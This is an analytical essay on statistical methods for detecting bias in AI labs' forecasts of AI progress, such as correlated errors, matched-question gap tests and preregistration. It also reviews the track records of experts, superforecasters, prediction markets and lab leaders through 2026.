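All these numbers hold only if the errors are independent. In AI they often won't be, because one surprising model can make many forecasts wrong at once. When OpenAI announced o3, the best score rose from 55% to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect a general capability.

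If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, then n forecasts carry as much information about the average as this many independent ones:

effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 30 forecasts with a correlation of 0.5, that is 30/15.5, or about 1.9.

| Correlation between errors | 30 forecasts are worth | 300 forecasts are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 300 | None |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 9.7 | 10 |
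| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

The last column is 1/ρ. Collecting more forecasts about the same year soon stops helping, because they all share that year's surprise. An analyst who ignored the correlation would be badly misled. With 30 forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, an ordinary t-test would find bias in an unbiased forecaster about 70% of the time. (The shared surprise shifts all the errors together, so they look tightly bunched around the wrong value.)

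Spreading the forecasts over time helps much more. Suppose the 30 forecasts come from six different years, five from each, and errors are correlated at 0.5 within a year but not between years. The 30 are then equivalent to ten independent forecasts. Even with hundreds of questions a year, each year would be equivalent to at most two independent forecasts, so reaching 32 would take 16 years. The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, but at 0.3 it would still take about ten years.

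The standard remedy is to cluster the errors, treating each group of related errors as a unit when calculating the uncertainty. Lab forecasts need clustering by period, because forecasts from the same period share surprises, and by question, because a lab may forecast the same milestone several times. The usual formulas for clustered standard errors work poorly with only a few clusters. A safer method is to average the errors within each year and run an exact test on the yearly averages. This test has the same limits as the coin toss. Five years of forecasts can't produce a significant result however many questions each year contains, and six years can only if all six average errors are in the same direction.

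Grouping can also change the estimate itself. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared real progress with the pace in their own scenario, *AI 2027*. When they averaged by category of prediction, progress was at 58–66% of the predicted pace. When they counted every prediction separately, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They prefer the first method. The scenario was too fast by either method, but adjusting its later dates would give noticeably different answers depending on which one was used.

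### Testing several labs at once

If an analyst tests five labs on four topics each, and the 20 tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level even if no lab is biased. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Campbell and Ghysels did this when they checked budget forecasts against three past values of the same economic variable, and required one of the three results to be significant at a third of the usual level. With 20 tests the threshold falls to 0.25%, and a lab would need ten errors out of ten in the same direction to reach it. The correction reduces false alarms but makes real biases harder to find, which is a serious drawback when the records are already short.

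A hierarchical model takes a different approach. It assumes that the labs' biases are scattered around a common average, and pulls each lab's estimate towards that average. The weight on the lab's own record is

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

where τ is how much true biases vary between labs, σ is the standard deviation of a lab's errors and n is its number of independent forecasts. Take a lab whose four benchmark forecasts have an average error of −15 points, when the average for all labs is −5. If σ is 12 and τ is 4, then w is 0.31 and the lab's estimated bias is about −8. That is a better guess than −15, which is probably partly bad luck.

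But the analyst has to choose τ, and data from a few labs provide little information about how labs vary, so the answer will depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions. Pooling also doesn't remove the effect of a surprise that hit every lab in the same year. The model would then assign high probability to a common bias when the errors really came from one event.

### Matched questions

A better design removes the effect of surprises that all forecasters share, as Frankel and Schreger's gap test did for government forecasts. If a lab and a group of outsiders answer the same question on the same day, a sudden advance changes both errors by the same amount, so it cancels out when one error is subtracted from the other. The following invented example covers a year in which AI advanced unusually fast.

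| Question | Lab forecast | Outsiders' forecast | Outcome | Lab error | Outsiders' error | Gap (lab − outsiders) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 62 | 80 | +10 | +18 | 8 |
| 2 | 55 | 50 | 75 | +20 | +25 | 5 |
| 3 | 80 | 73 | 78 | −2 | +5 | 7 |
| 4 | 45 | 39 | 60 | +15 | +21 | 6 |
| 5 | 62 | 58 | 85 | +23 | +27 | 4 |
| 6 | 50 | 44 | 49 | −1 | +5 | 6 |
| Average | | | | +10.8 | +16.8 | 6.0 |

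The lab's errors range from −2 to +23, and their average has a standard error of 4.3. The gaps range only from 4 to 8, with a standard error of 0.6 for their average. The lab clearly expects more progress than the outsiders do, but it was also closer to the truth that year, so the gap does not measure the lab's bias. The lab may know something the outsiders don't, or it may always forecast six points more than they do and have looked more accurate because progress was fast that year.

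Matching helps more when the two groups' errors are more strongly correlated. If the errors are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.9, the gaps between them have a standard deviation less than half that of the errors. Detecting a difference of half the errors' standard deviation then takes about nine independent questions instead of more than 30.

The gaps aren't fully independent either, because an optimistic lab will raise all its forecasts in the same round. If each round has 12 questions and the gaps within it have a correlation of 0.5, a round counts as about 1.8 independent questions, so five rounds would supply the nine. But an exact test on five round averages can't reach the 5% level, so a sensible plan would have at least six. Six quarterly rounds would take a year and a half, whereas a test of the lab's errors alone would need about 17 years with 12 such questions a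 year.

Finding out who was right still requires outcomes. Once the questions resolve, the analyst can fit

lab error = c − γ × gap + noise

As in the test on governments, γ is the share of the gap that a reader should discount. This regression will take longer than measuring the gap, but unlike a simple average, it can use differences between questions answered in the same year.

This doesn't require the AI labs' cooperation. When an executive makes a dated forecast, the analyst can turn it into a question and put it to outsiders the same day, without telling them what the executive said. Existing comparisons are looser. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts "fall far short" of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence, but the leaders weren't answering the panel's questions.

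Their results also suggest caution about comparing one executive with a panel's median. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, so any single member could be far from the median for reasons unrelated to working at a lab. The analyst should check where the executive would rank among individual panelists and collect forecasts from several people at each company.

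### Comparing what a lab tells different audiences

An analyst can also compare what a lab tells different audiences. If a company tells investors that a milestone will come in 2027 and tells a regulator in the same month that it will come in 2029, the analyst can see the difference without waiting for the outcome. A mistaken belief would affect both statements equally, so it would not explain the difference. If investors got the earlier date in all of six such pairs, the sign test would again give a two-sided p-value of 0.031.

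Comparing statements is hard because they have to concern the same event. Anthropic published two descriptions of powerful AI in March 2025 that differed in confidence, even though both were for the same policy debate. Statements can also differ because lawyers soften securities filings, or because a chief executive and a policy team honestly disagree. The best comparison is between statements by the same person, coded by people who don't know which audience each statement was for.

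Statements to staff would be the most revealing, since a company that plans its hiring and computing around a later date than it announces probably believes the later one. But outsiders see internal plans mainly when someone leaks them or a court makes them public, and the leaked ones are unlikely to be typical. Companies can also set deliberately ambitious targets for staff. If a company gives different forecasts to different audiences, it is adjusting its message for at least one of them, but outsiders can't tell from the difference alone which forecast it believes.

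### Fixing the rules first

Much of this depends on which questions an analyst counts, how they group them and which outsiders they use. Publicly registering the plan before the outcomes arrive prevents the analyst from adjusting these choices after seeing the results. The plan should specify one main test, the direction of each question, whose measurement settles each outcome and what happens if a benchmark changes. That last rule would have covered the late revision of the OSWorld score.

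The test plan should also specify when the test will happen. An analyst who runs a 5% test as each fifth of the data arrives, and stops as soon as one is significant, will find bias in about 14% of unbiased forecasters. People who publish running scorecards of AI predictions are always in this position, whether or not they calculate a p-value.

Registration doesn't help with forecasts whose outcomes are already known. It also lets labs know in advance that their statements will be scored, so they may become more careful or more vague.

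### Could AI systems be the outsiders?

Finding outsiders to answer every question has been the expensive part. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. An AI system can answer on the day the lab makes its statement, and can answer 50 related questions as well.

AI forecasting systems are now good enough to consider. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the summer 2026 round of Metaculus's comparison, a team of the ten best AI systems finished 0.26 points per question behind ten professional forecasters (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the gap was 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion using different questions, though it has to extrapolate from human forecasts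 made in 2024.

Using many AI systems at once adds little. Spiro (2026, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*) gave 568 resolved questions to three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Three people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2, which is typical of human crowds, would be equivalent to 2.1. Including weak systems can even make the combined forecast worse. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 AI systems finished 12 points behind the professionals.

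The known biases don't all point the same way. Spiro's three models gave events probabilities that were 7 to 14 percentage points too high on average. On a question about whether AI will pass some milestone, that bias would make them overestimate the speed of progress. But Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, found that all six models they tested dated scientific advances too late. The dates from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were late by an average of 9.5 months. Part of this may come from the choice of events, since all the advances had happened by March 2026, which excludes any that the models expected by then but that hadn't happened. The models also performed close to chance at predicting whether an advance would happen at all.

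AI forecasters have their worst reputation on questions about AI progress. Alexander writes that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one that September. If the comparison forecasts predict progress that is too slow, a well-calibrated lab will seem to predict progress that is too fast. The analyst can only tell this apart from real bias at the lab by scoring the AI system's own errors on the same questions.

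The forecasting systems may also not be independent of the labs. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that nobody has established whether the top systems make their own forecasts or mostly aggregate market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake too, but the point matters here because a system that reads the news will also read what lab executives predict. Any weight it gives those predictions will shrink the gap between its forecasts and the labs'. Many of the systems also run on models that the labs built. A prudent test would withhold the lab's statement from the system and avoid judging Anthropic's forecasts with a system based only on Claude.

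Many lab forecasts are conditional, for example on computing power continuing to grow. Alexander reports that AI systems tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions, so a small human panel is still the safer comparison for those forecasts.

An analyst also cannot ask today's AI systems what they would have predicted in 2023, because their training data may contain the answers. Spiro flagged 27% of his questions as probably affected by this problem. AI systems can therefore provide outside forecasts to compare with those labs make from now on, but comparisons for older lab forecasts have to use what people wrote down at the time.

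## How have outside experts and prediction platforms done on AI?

In forecasts that have now resolved, experts, superforecasters and the public outside the labs have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress since 2022, especially in mathematics and revenue. The exceptions include forecasts about one of the best-known software benchmarks, forecasts about public concern over AI, and a scenario intended to describe very fast progress.

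### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve and gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

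| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. How surprising this is depends on how closely the four results were linked, and the same improvements in AI drove all of them. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' would imply 1 in 500. If they were certain to happen or fail together, the chance could be as high as 2.3% for the superforecasters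 and 8.6% for the experts.

The Olympiad question also asked for a year, so it could be scored in 2025 only because the medal came early. Without that question, the averages rise to 12.2% and 30%, and the superforecasters' forecasts are consistent with a chance of up to 7.2% that all the remaining results would occur. The tournament is therefore good evidence of the direction of people's errors in those years, but much weaker evidence of a lasting bias.

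Both the superforecasters and the experts expected climate technology to advance faster than it did. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about technology. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

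Individual forecasters in both groups didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate but still didn't beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which such rules predict well. A no-change rule would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks.

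### The expert panel

The same institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began in June 2025 and surveys its members every month. Murphy and colleagues describe 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, policy specialists and technical staff at frontier AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the surveys. The panel includes industry insiders, but this seems to matter little because their forecasts barely differ from those of the other experts.

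Most of the panel's questions concern 2030 or later. A few have already resolved, and for others, results already show which way the forecasts were wrong.

| Question | Median forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score by end of 2030 | Experts 33% | At least 33% |
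| Longest task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The experts' largest miss was on FrontierMath. Only 23% of them had a median forecast of 90% or more by 2030, and AI passed that level more than three years early. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and the corrected test may be easier to score well on if some of the old answers were wrong. But most of the panel's forecasts were too low even for the old problems. The best score on those had already reached about 40% by the end of 2025, while Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which he says was higher than most of the panel.

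Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast AI scores on the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a score of 33% at the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the panel made its forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

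However, a reader pointed out in a comment on that article that the section had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. A model that would solve a third of such problems on average might get anywhere from two to eight right by chance, and the experts' forecast of 14% amounts to two. The question also counts the best score on any set of problems, so later, lower scores can't cancel out a lucky one. Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025, or eight out of 15. The experts underestimated progress by either figure, but neither is a good measure of how far off they were.

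The task-length forecasts come from a later survey, held between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and use a stricter standard than the 50% success rate usually quoted from METR. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which brought the record close to the panel's year-end forecasts. Even if the record then doubled only every seven months, slower than its recent pace, it would reach about 6.7 hours by the end of December.

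In that survey, the superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) and the public (2037). In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected slower progress than experts did, so a planner who still adjusted for that difference would be correcting in the wrong direction.

Use of AI at work also grew a little faster than expected, but the starting figure is too uncertain for this to reveal much about the forecasters' accuracy. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The panel had seen a starting figure of 2% for late 2024, but a revised version of the study behind it gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, which is wider than the forecast error.

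Todd chose which of the panel's questions to discuss, mostly ones he had answered himself, so his account doesn't cover the panel's full record. He does include his own forecast that the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, which may prove too high.

### Why careful people were too slow

Todd blames two habits. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread low benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% can reflect as much underlying progress as one from 10% to 20%, but it looks trivial on a chart.

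The first habit is a reasonable response to uncertainty, and others shared it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a 24-hour task length, which she more than quadrupled in March. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives her reasoning for the January forecast. The best model at the time managed about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She added a few hours in case the recent speed-up was real.

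The halfway forecasts all depended on the same uncertain trend. They were too slow because progress didn't slow, and they would have been too fast if it had. The misses on mathematics, coding and task length are therefore closer to one large surprise than to a dozen small ones.

### A survey of enthusiasts

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, mostly readers of its newsletter and its posts on X. According to Epoch AI, half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most of those who had worked on AI had done so for five years or less.

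Respondents predicted benchmark results well, and their average error was well within what chance could produce. Their largest miss was on cybersecurity, where they underestimated progress by 20 points. This may be partly because they misjudged what labs would report rather than what AI could do, since many expected labs to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test.

They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three happened, though their probabilities implied that only one or two would. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, before the question about it could resolve.

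The largest error was on revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The low starting figure therefore explains roughly 40% of the shortfall, and the rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in 2025, faster than respondents expected.

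Respondents overestimated, however, how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, up from about 0.4%, but the actual figure was about 0.6%. Epoch AI suspects that many people simply chose a small round number, which would make the question a poor test of judgement.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but they were no more accurate. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was also almost unrelated to beliefs about catastrophe by 2100. A planner choosing between two people's dates for AGI therefore learns little from how well each has predicted benchmarks a year ahead.

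### Surveys of AI researchers

The surveys led by Katja Grace cover a much broader group, people who have published at leading AI conferences. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, who each estimated when four of 39 tasks would become feasible. Of the 32 tasks that also appeared in 2022, the predicted date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, with an average shift of one year. Grace and colleagues defined a task as feasible if a well-funded lab could do it within a year if it chose to. That definition is sensible, but it makes the forecasts hard to score because a task can be feasible for years before anyone does it.

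The clearest miss is on mathematics. Respondents to the December 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though as of October nobody had formally validated the result.

The 28-year miss is weak evidence that the researchers forecast badly, because a median reveals little about how likely they thought an early solution was. A forecaster who gives an event the same chance each year until it happens, with a median 30 years away, gives it about a 4% chance of happening within the first 21 months. In a survey with dozens of milestones, one or two should arrive that early even if the forecasts are good, and those are the first that anyone can score. The hundreds of other open problems that AI had solved by October are stronger evidence against the forecasts.

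AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* criticizes headlines that quote a single year. It suggests saying that respondents to the 2023 survey gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. They also gave machines a 10% chance of beating people at every task by 2027, so they were not confidently predicting slow progress.

The expert panel's forecasts were closer on mathematics, but they still underestimated the speed of progress. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had given only a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

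### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of very fast progress, is a scenario that describes month by month how AI might reach superhuman ability by the end of 2027. It includes numbers that people could check.

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something the scenario placed 12 months after publication would take about 18 months. A preliminary estimate in July, based on more data, was 75%. In August Lifland and colleagues estimated 70% to 90%.

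Results varied widely around the average. The scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. It also had companies worth $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI didn't reach that valuation until October. Revenue exceeded the scenario's figures. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The gap was wider by September 2026, for which the scenario gave the largest AI company $38 billion and Todd puts Anthropic at around $65 billion.

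For task length, the result depends on which version of the forecast is scored, because the authors published a graph with a mistake in it. Progress ran at 66% of the pace on that graph and 104% of the pace their model was meant to show. Analysts should use the 66% figure to score what readers saw and the 104% figure to judge what the authors believed.

"Too fast" also needs care, because 2027 was the authors' most likely year for AGI, and their medians were somewhat later. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, as theirs did, events will usually happen after the most likely year even if the forecast is good. The authors should therefore have expected some of the shortfall from 100%.

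AI progress later caught up with the scenario on its central measure, how much AI speeds up AI research. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's November 2026 estimate for Anthropic that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a level the scenario does not reach until five months later. The forecast was clearly too fast in February but might turn out too slow on this measure. The estimate is rough and covers only one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

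The authors graded their own work, which would normally be a reason for suspicion. But they published their data and reported a result that made the scenario look worse than some of its admirers believed.

### Prediction platforms

Prediction platforms have a much longer record than any of these surveys, but little of it concerns AI. *The knowability of the future* examines about one million resolved contracts from four prediction platforms, covering twelve subject areas and horizons from hours to years. It reports that market probabilities were highly calibrated, meaning that events priced at 70% happened about 70% of the time. If that held for AI, a planner could use the market price of an event as its probability.

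*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) gives reason to doubt it. Le analysed 353 million trades on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025, and fitted the calibration regression separately by subject and by time left until the contract closed. A slope (b) above 1 means prices were too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they were too extreme. These are the slopes for Kalshi.

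| Subject | Last hour | One to two days before | More than a month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

For most subjects, prices were reasonable near closing but too close to 50% a month or more ahead. Political prices were too close to 50% at almost every horizon, and Le found the same on Polymarket. Political contracts between a week and a month from closing had a slope of 1.83, which means that a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of about 83%.

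These results are compatible with excellent calibration overall, because most contracts are about other things. Sports and cryptocurrency made up 63% of Kalshi's markets in Le's data, and politics only 3%. If 1% of contracts concerned AI, and AI milestones happened 20 percentage points more often than their prices implied, the calibration curve for all contracts would move by about 0.2 points, too little to notice.

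AI isn't one of Le's six subjects. On Polymarket, contracts about technology launches fall into a leftover category with celebrity events. We also can't apply the slopes from another subject to AI, because his model predicted poorly when he left out a whole subject and used the others to predict it.

Applying calibration estimates from other subjects to AI could even get the direction of the error wrong. With a zero intercept and the slope for sports more than a month ahead, a contract priced at 10 cents has about a 2% chance of paying out. If AI contracts behaved like that, a market that gave a breakthrough a 10% chance would be far too optimistic about the pace of progress. Yet superforecasters in 2022 gave an average of about 10% to four AI results that all happened. A tendency to predict AI progress too early or too late would appear mainly in the intercept, and an intercept estimated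 from basketball games doesn't measure that tendency.

A separate test for AI would need many resolved questions spread over several years, since one surprising year can make a calibrated market look biased on all of them. It would also need active markets, and some AI questions attract very few forecasters. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) at one stage had 15 forecasters and a median of 65.7%. The outcome was 40.7%, below the crowd's middle 50% range. This small crowd overestimated progress by 25 points on the same benchmark on which the expert panel later greatly underestimated it. The community's last estimate, 42.4%, was close, but a year's best score is much easier to forecast once most of the year is over.

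Resolution rules can also make a platform's record lag behind events. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has only 17 forecasters, and their median date for an AI system to solve a Millennium Prize Problem is December 2035. The question requires the system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so it can stay open long after mathematicians have accepted a solution.

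### Benchmarks and the rest of the world

Forecasters might underestimate test scores and overestimate AI's practical effects, because a model can pass exams long before businesses learn to use it. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's version of this idea, that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but more useful at the rate predicted by people who don't. Epoch AI offers some support for the idea, saying that benchmark tasks in AI research tend to be tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real research on millions of lines of code.

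The forecasts don't divide that neatly.

| Outcome | Usual error |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, cybersecurity and computer-use scores | Too slow |
| SWE-bench Verified | Too fast |
| AI companies' revenue | Too slow |
| Use of AI at work | Slightly too slow, if at all |
| Public concern about technology | Too fast |
| Economy-wide growth and employment | About right up to October 2026 |

Revenue doesn't fit Patel's idea well. It measures what customers will pay for AI, and the enthusiasts, the superforecasters and *AI 2027* all underestimated it. The last row comes from Todd, who says he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on growth or employment by now, and that there haven't been any. A forecast of no change is easy to get right when change is slow, so this is weaker evidence of skill than a correct revenue forecast would be.

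AI revenue can grow quickly without much change in employment. Even $100 billion a year is small next to the American economy, and a few industries that spend heavily on AI could supply much of it while most workplaces change little. A forecaster could therefore underestimate AI revenue and overestimate the effect on jobs in the same year. An analyst who compares a lab with these groups should compare each kind of outcome separately, because outsiders who underestimated revenue by half are a poor benchmark for a lab's revenue forecast but may be a good one for its unemployment forecast.

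## How have the labs' own predictions turned out?

Outsiders mostly underestimated AI's progress, but the labs' record depends on when they made the forecast. Lab leaders overestimated the pace of progress in their best-known forecasts up to March 2025, but those from October 2025 onwards have been about right or too slow.

| Who and when | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
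| Musk (xAI), April 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Missed | At least 11 months late |
| Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | First AI agents "may" join the workforce | End of 2025 | Disputed | Late, unless a few early agents count |
| Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed on most readings | Probably eight months late or more for code merged at Anthropic |
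| Anthropic, October 2025 | Annualised revenue of $20–26 billion | End of 2026 | About $65 billion by September | At least three months early |
| Altman, October 2025 | "Plausible" that OpenAI will have an intern-level research assistant | September 2026 | OpenAI announced one on 6 September | On time, by OpenAI's definition |
| Altman, November 2025 | OpenAI's annualised revenue above $20 billion | End of 2025 | About $20 billion | On time |
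| OpenAI, November 2025 | AI capable of "very small discoveries" | 2026 | Hundreds of open mathematics problems solved by October | On time, and far exceeded |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | AI capable of "more significant discoveries" | 2028 and beyond | A Millennium Prize Problem apparently solved in September 2026 | About 15 months early |

Musk's milestone still hasn't clearly been reached. AI can now solve mathematics problems that no one had been able to solve, but OpenAI's agents complete only 46% of the delegated research tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

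Altman's forecast about agents arguably shouldn't count, because he wrote only that "we may see" the first agents join the workforce. AI Forecast Ledger grades it as missed, and the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, also assumes it failed. But someone who reads "first" literally could count it as correct, because programmers were already handing work to agents in 2025.

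Anthropic's revenue figures come from internal projections that Reuters reported in October 2025, so they are lab forecasts only in a loose sense. The base case was $20 billion and the best case was $26 billion. Todd puts the company's revenue at around $65 billion by September 2026. Altman's revenue forecast was public, but he made it with less than two months of the year left, so it shows little about his foresight.

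The change between the earlier and later forecasts has at least two possible explanations, and eight forecasts are too few to distinguish them. AI progress may have sped up enough to overtake forecasts made in late 2025. The kind of statement also changed. The early misses come from interviews and a blog post, while most of the later forecasts are company plans or projections, which companies probably prepare more carefully. The table is also incomplete, because it includes only forecasts prominent enough for other people to record.

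Less famous forecasts by lab staff may have turned out differently. jessicata lists one by Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, who predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work alone for eight hours by mid-2026. At a 50% success rate, Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours four to five months early. At an 80% success rate, the longest any model had managed by May 2026 was 3.1 hours.

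### Did OpenAI get its research intern?

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI chose the target, defined it, and measured and graded the result itself. The September definition also leaves out the hundreds of thousands of GPUs that Altman had originally specified.

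Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how heavily its researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. The 3.1 figure includes time agents spend on runs that fail, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that it measures the work OpenAI gives to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

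Success rates are better evidence. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes of agents' tasks and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once.

The 46% figure for two-to-four-hour tasks came out in November, two months after OpenAI said it had its intern. A system can fail most half-day tasks and still complete some that take days, so the figure doesn't contradict the definition. But someone scoring the forecast who took "can" in that definition to mean finishing multi-day tasks reliably would record a miss.

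Human interns also need supervision and often fail. In July the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. He has a stake in the answer, but he had also used the system. On balance, OpenAI's prediction seems to have come true on a lenient but defensible reading. It is a weak test of the company's foresight, because OpenAI controlled both the work and how it was judged.

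### The discoveries arrived early

In late 2025, MIT Technology Review wrote that the heads of top AI companies "made promises they couldn't keep", including that AI would make scientific discoveries. Within a year AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's forecast of "very small discoveries" in 2026 was too cautious, even though the company presumably knew its own models better than almost anyone.

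Grading forecasts only as hits or misses ignores how close they came. In 2024, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. jessicata rightly graded this false, but AI apparently solved one about nine months after the deadline. That made McLau's forecast far closer than the surveyed researchers' median of about 2054.

Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted this. In July 2025 Schmidt said world-class AI mathematicians would likely emerge within a year, a prediction the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy". Schmidt was off by a few months at most. He no longer speaks for a lab, so his prediction counts toward the wider industry's record.

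### Anthropic's date for "powerful AI"

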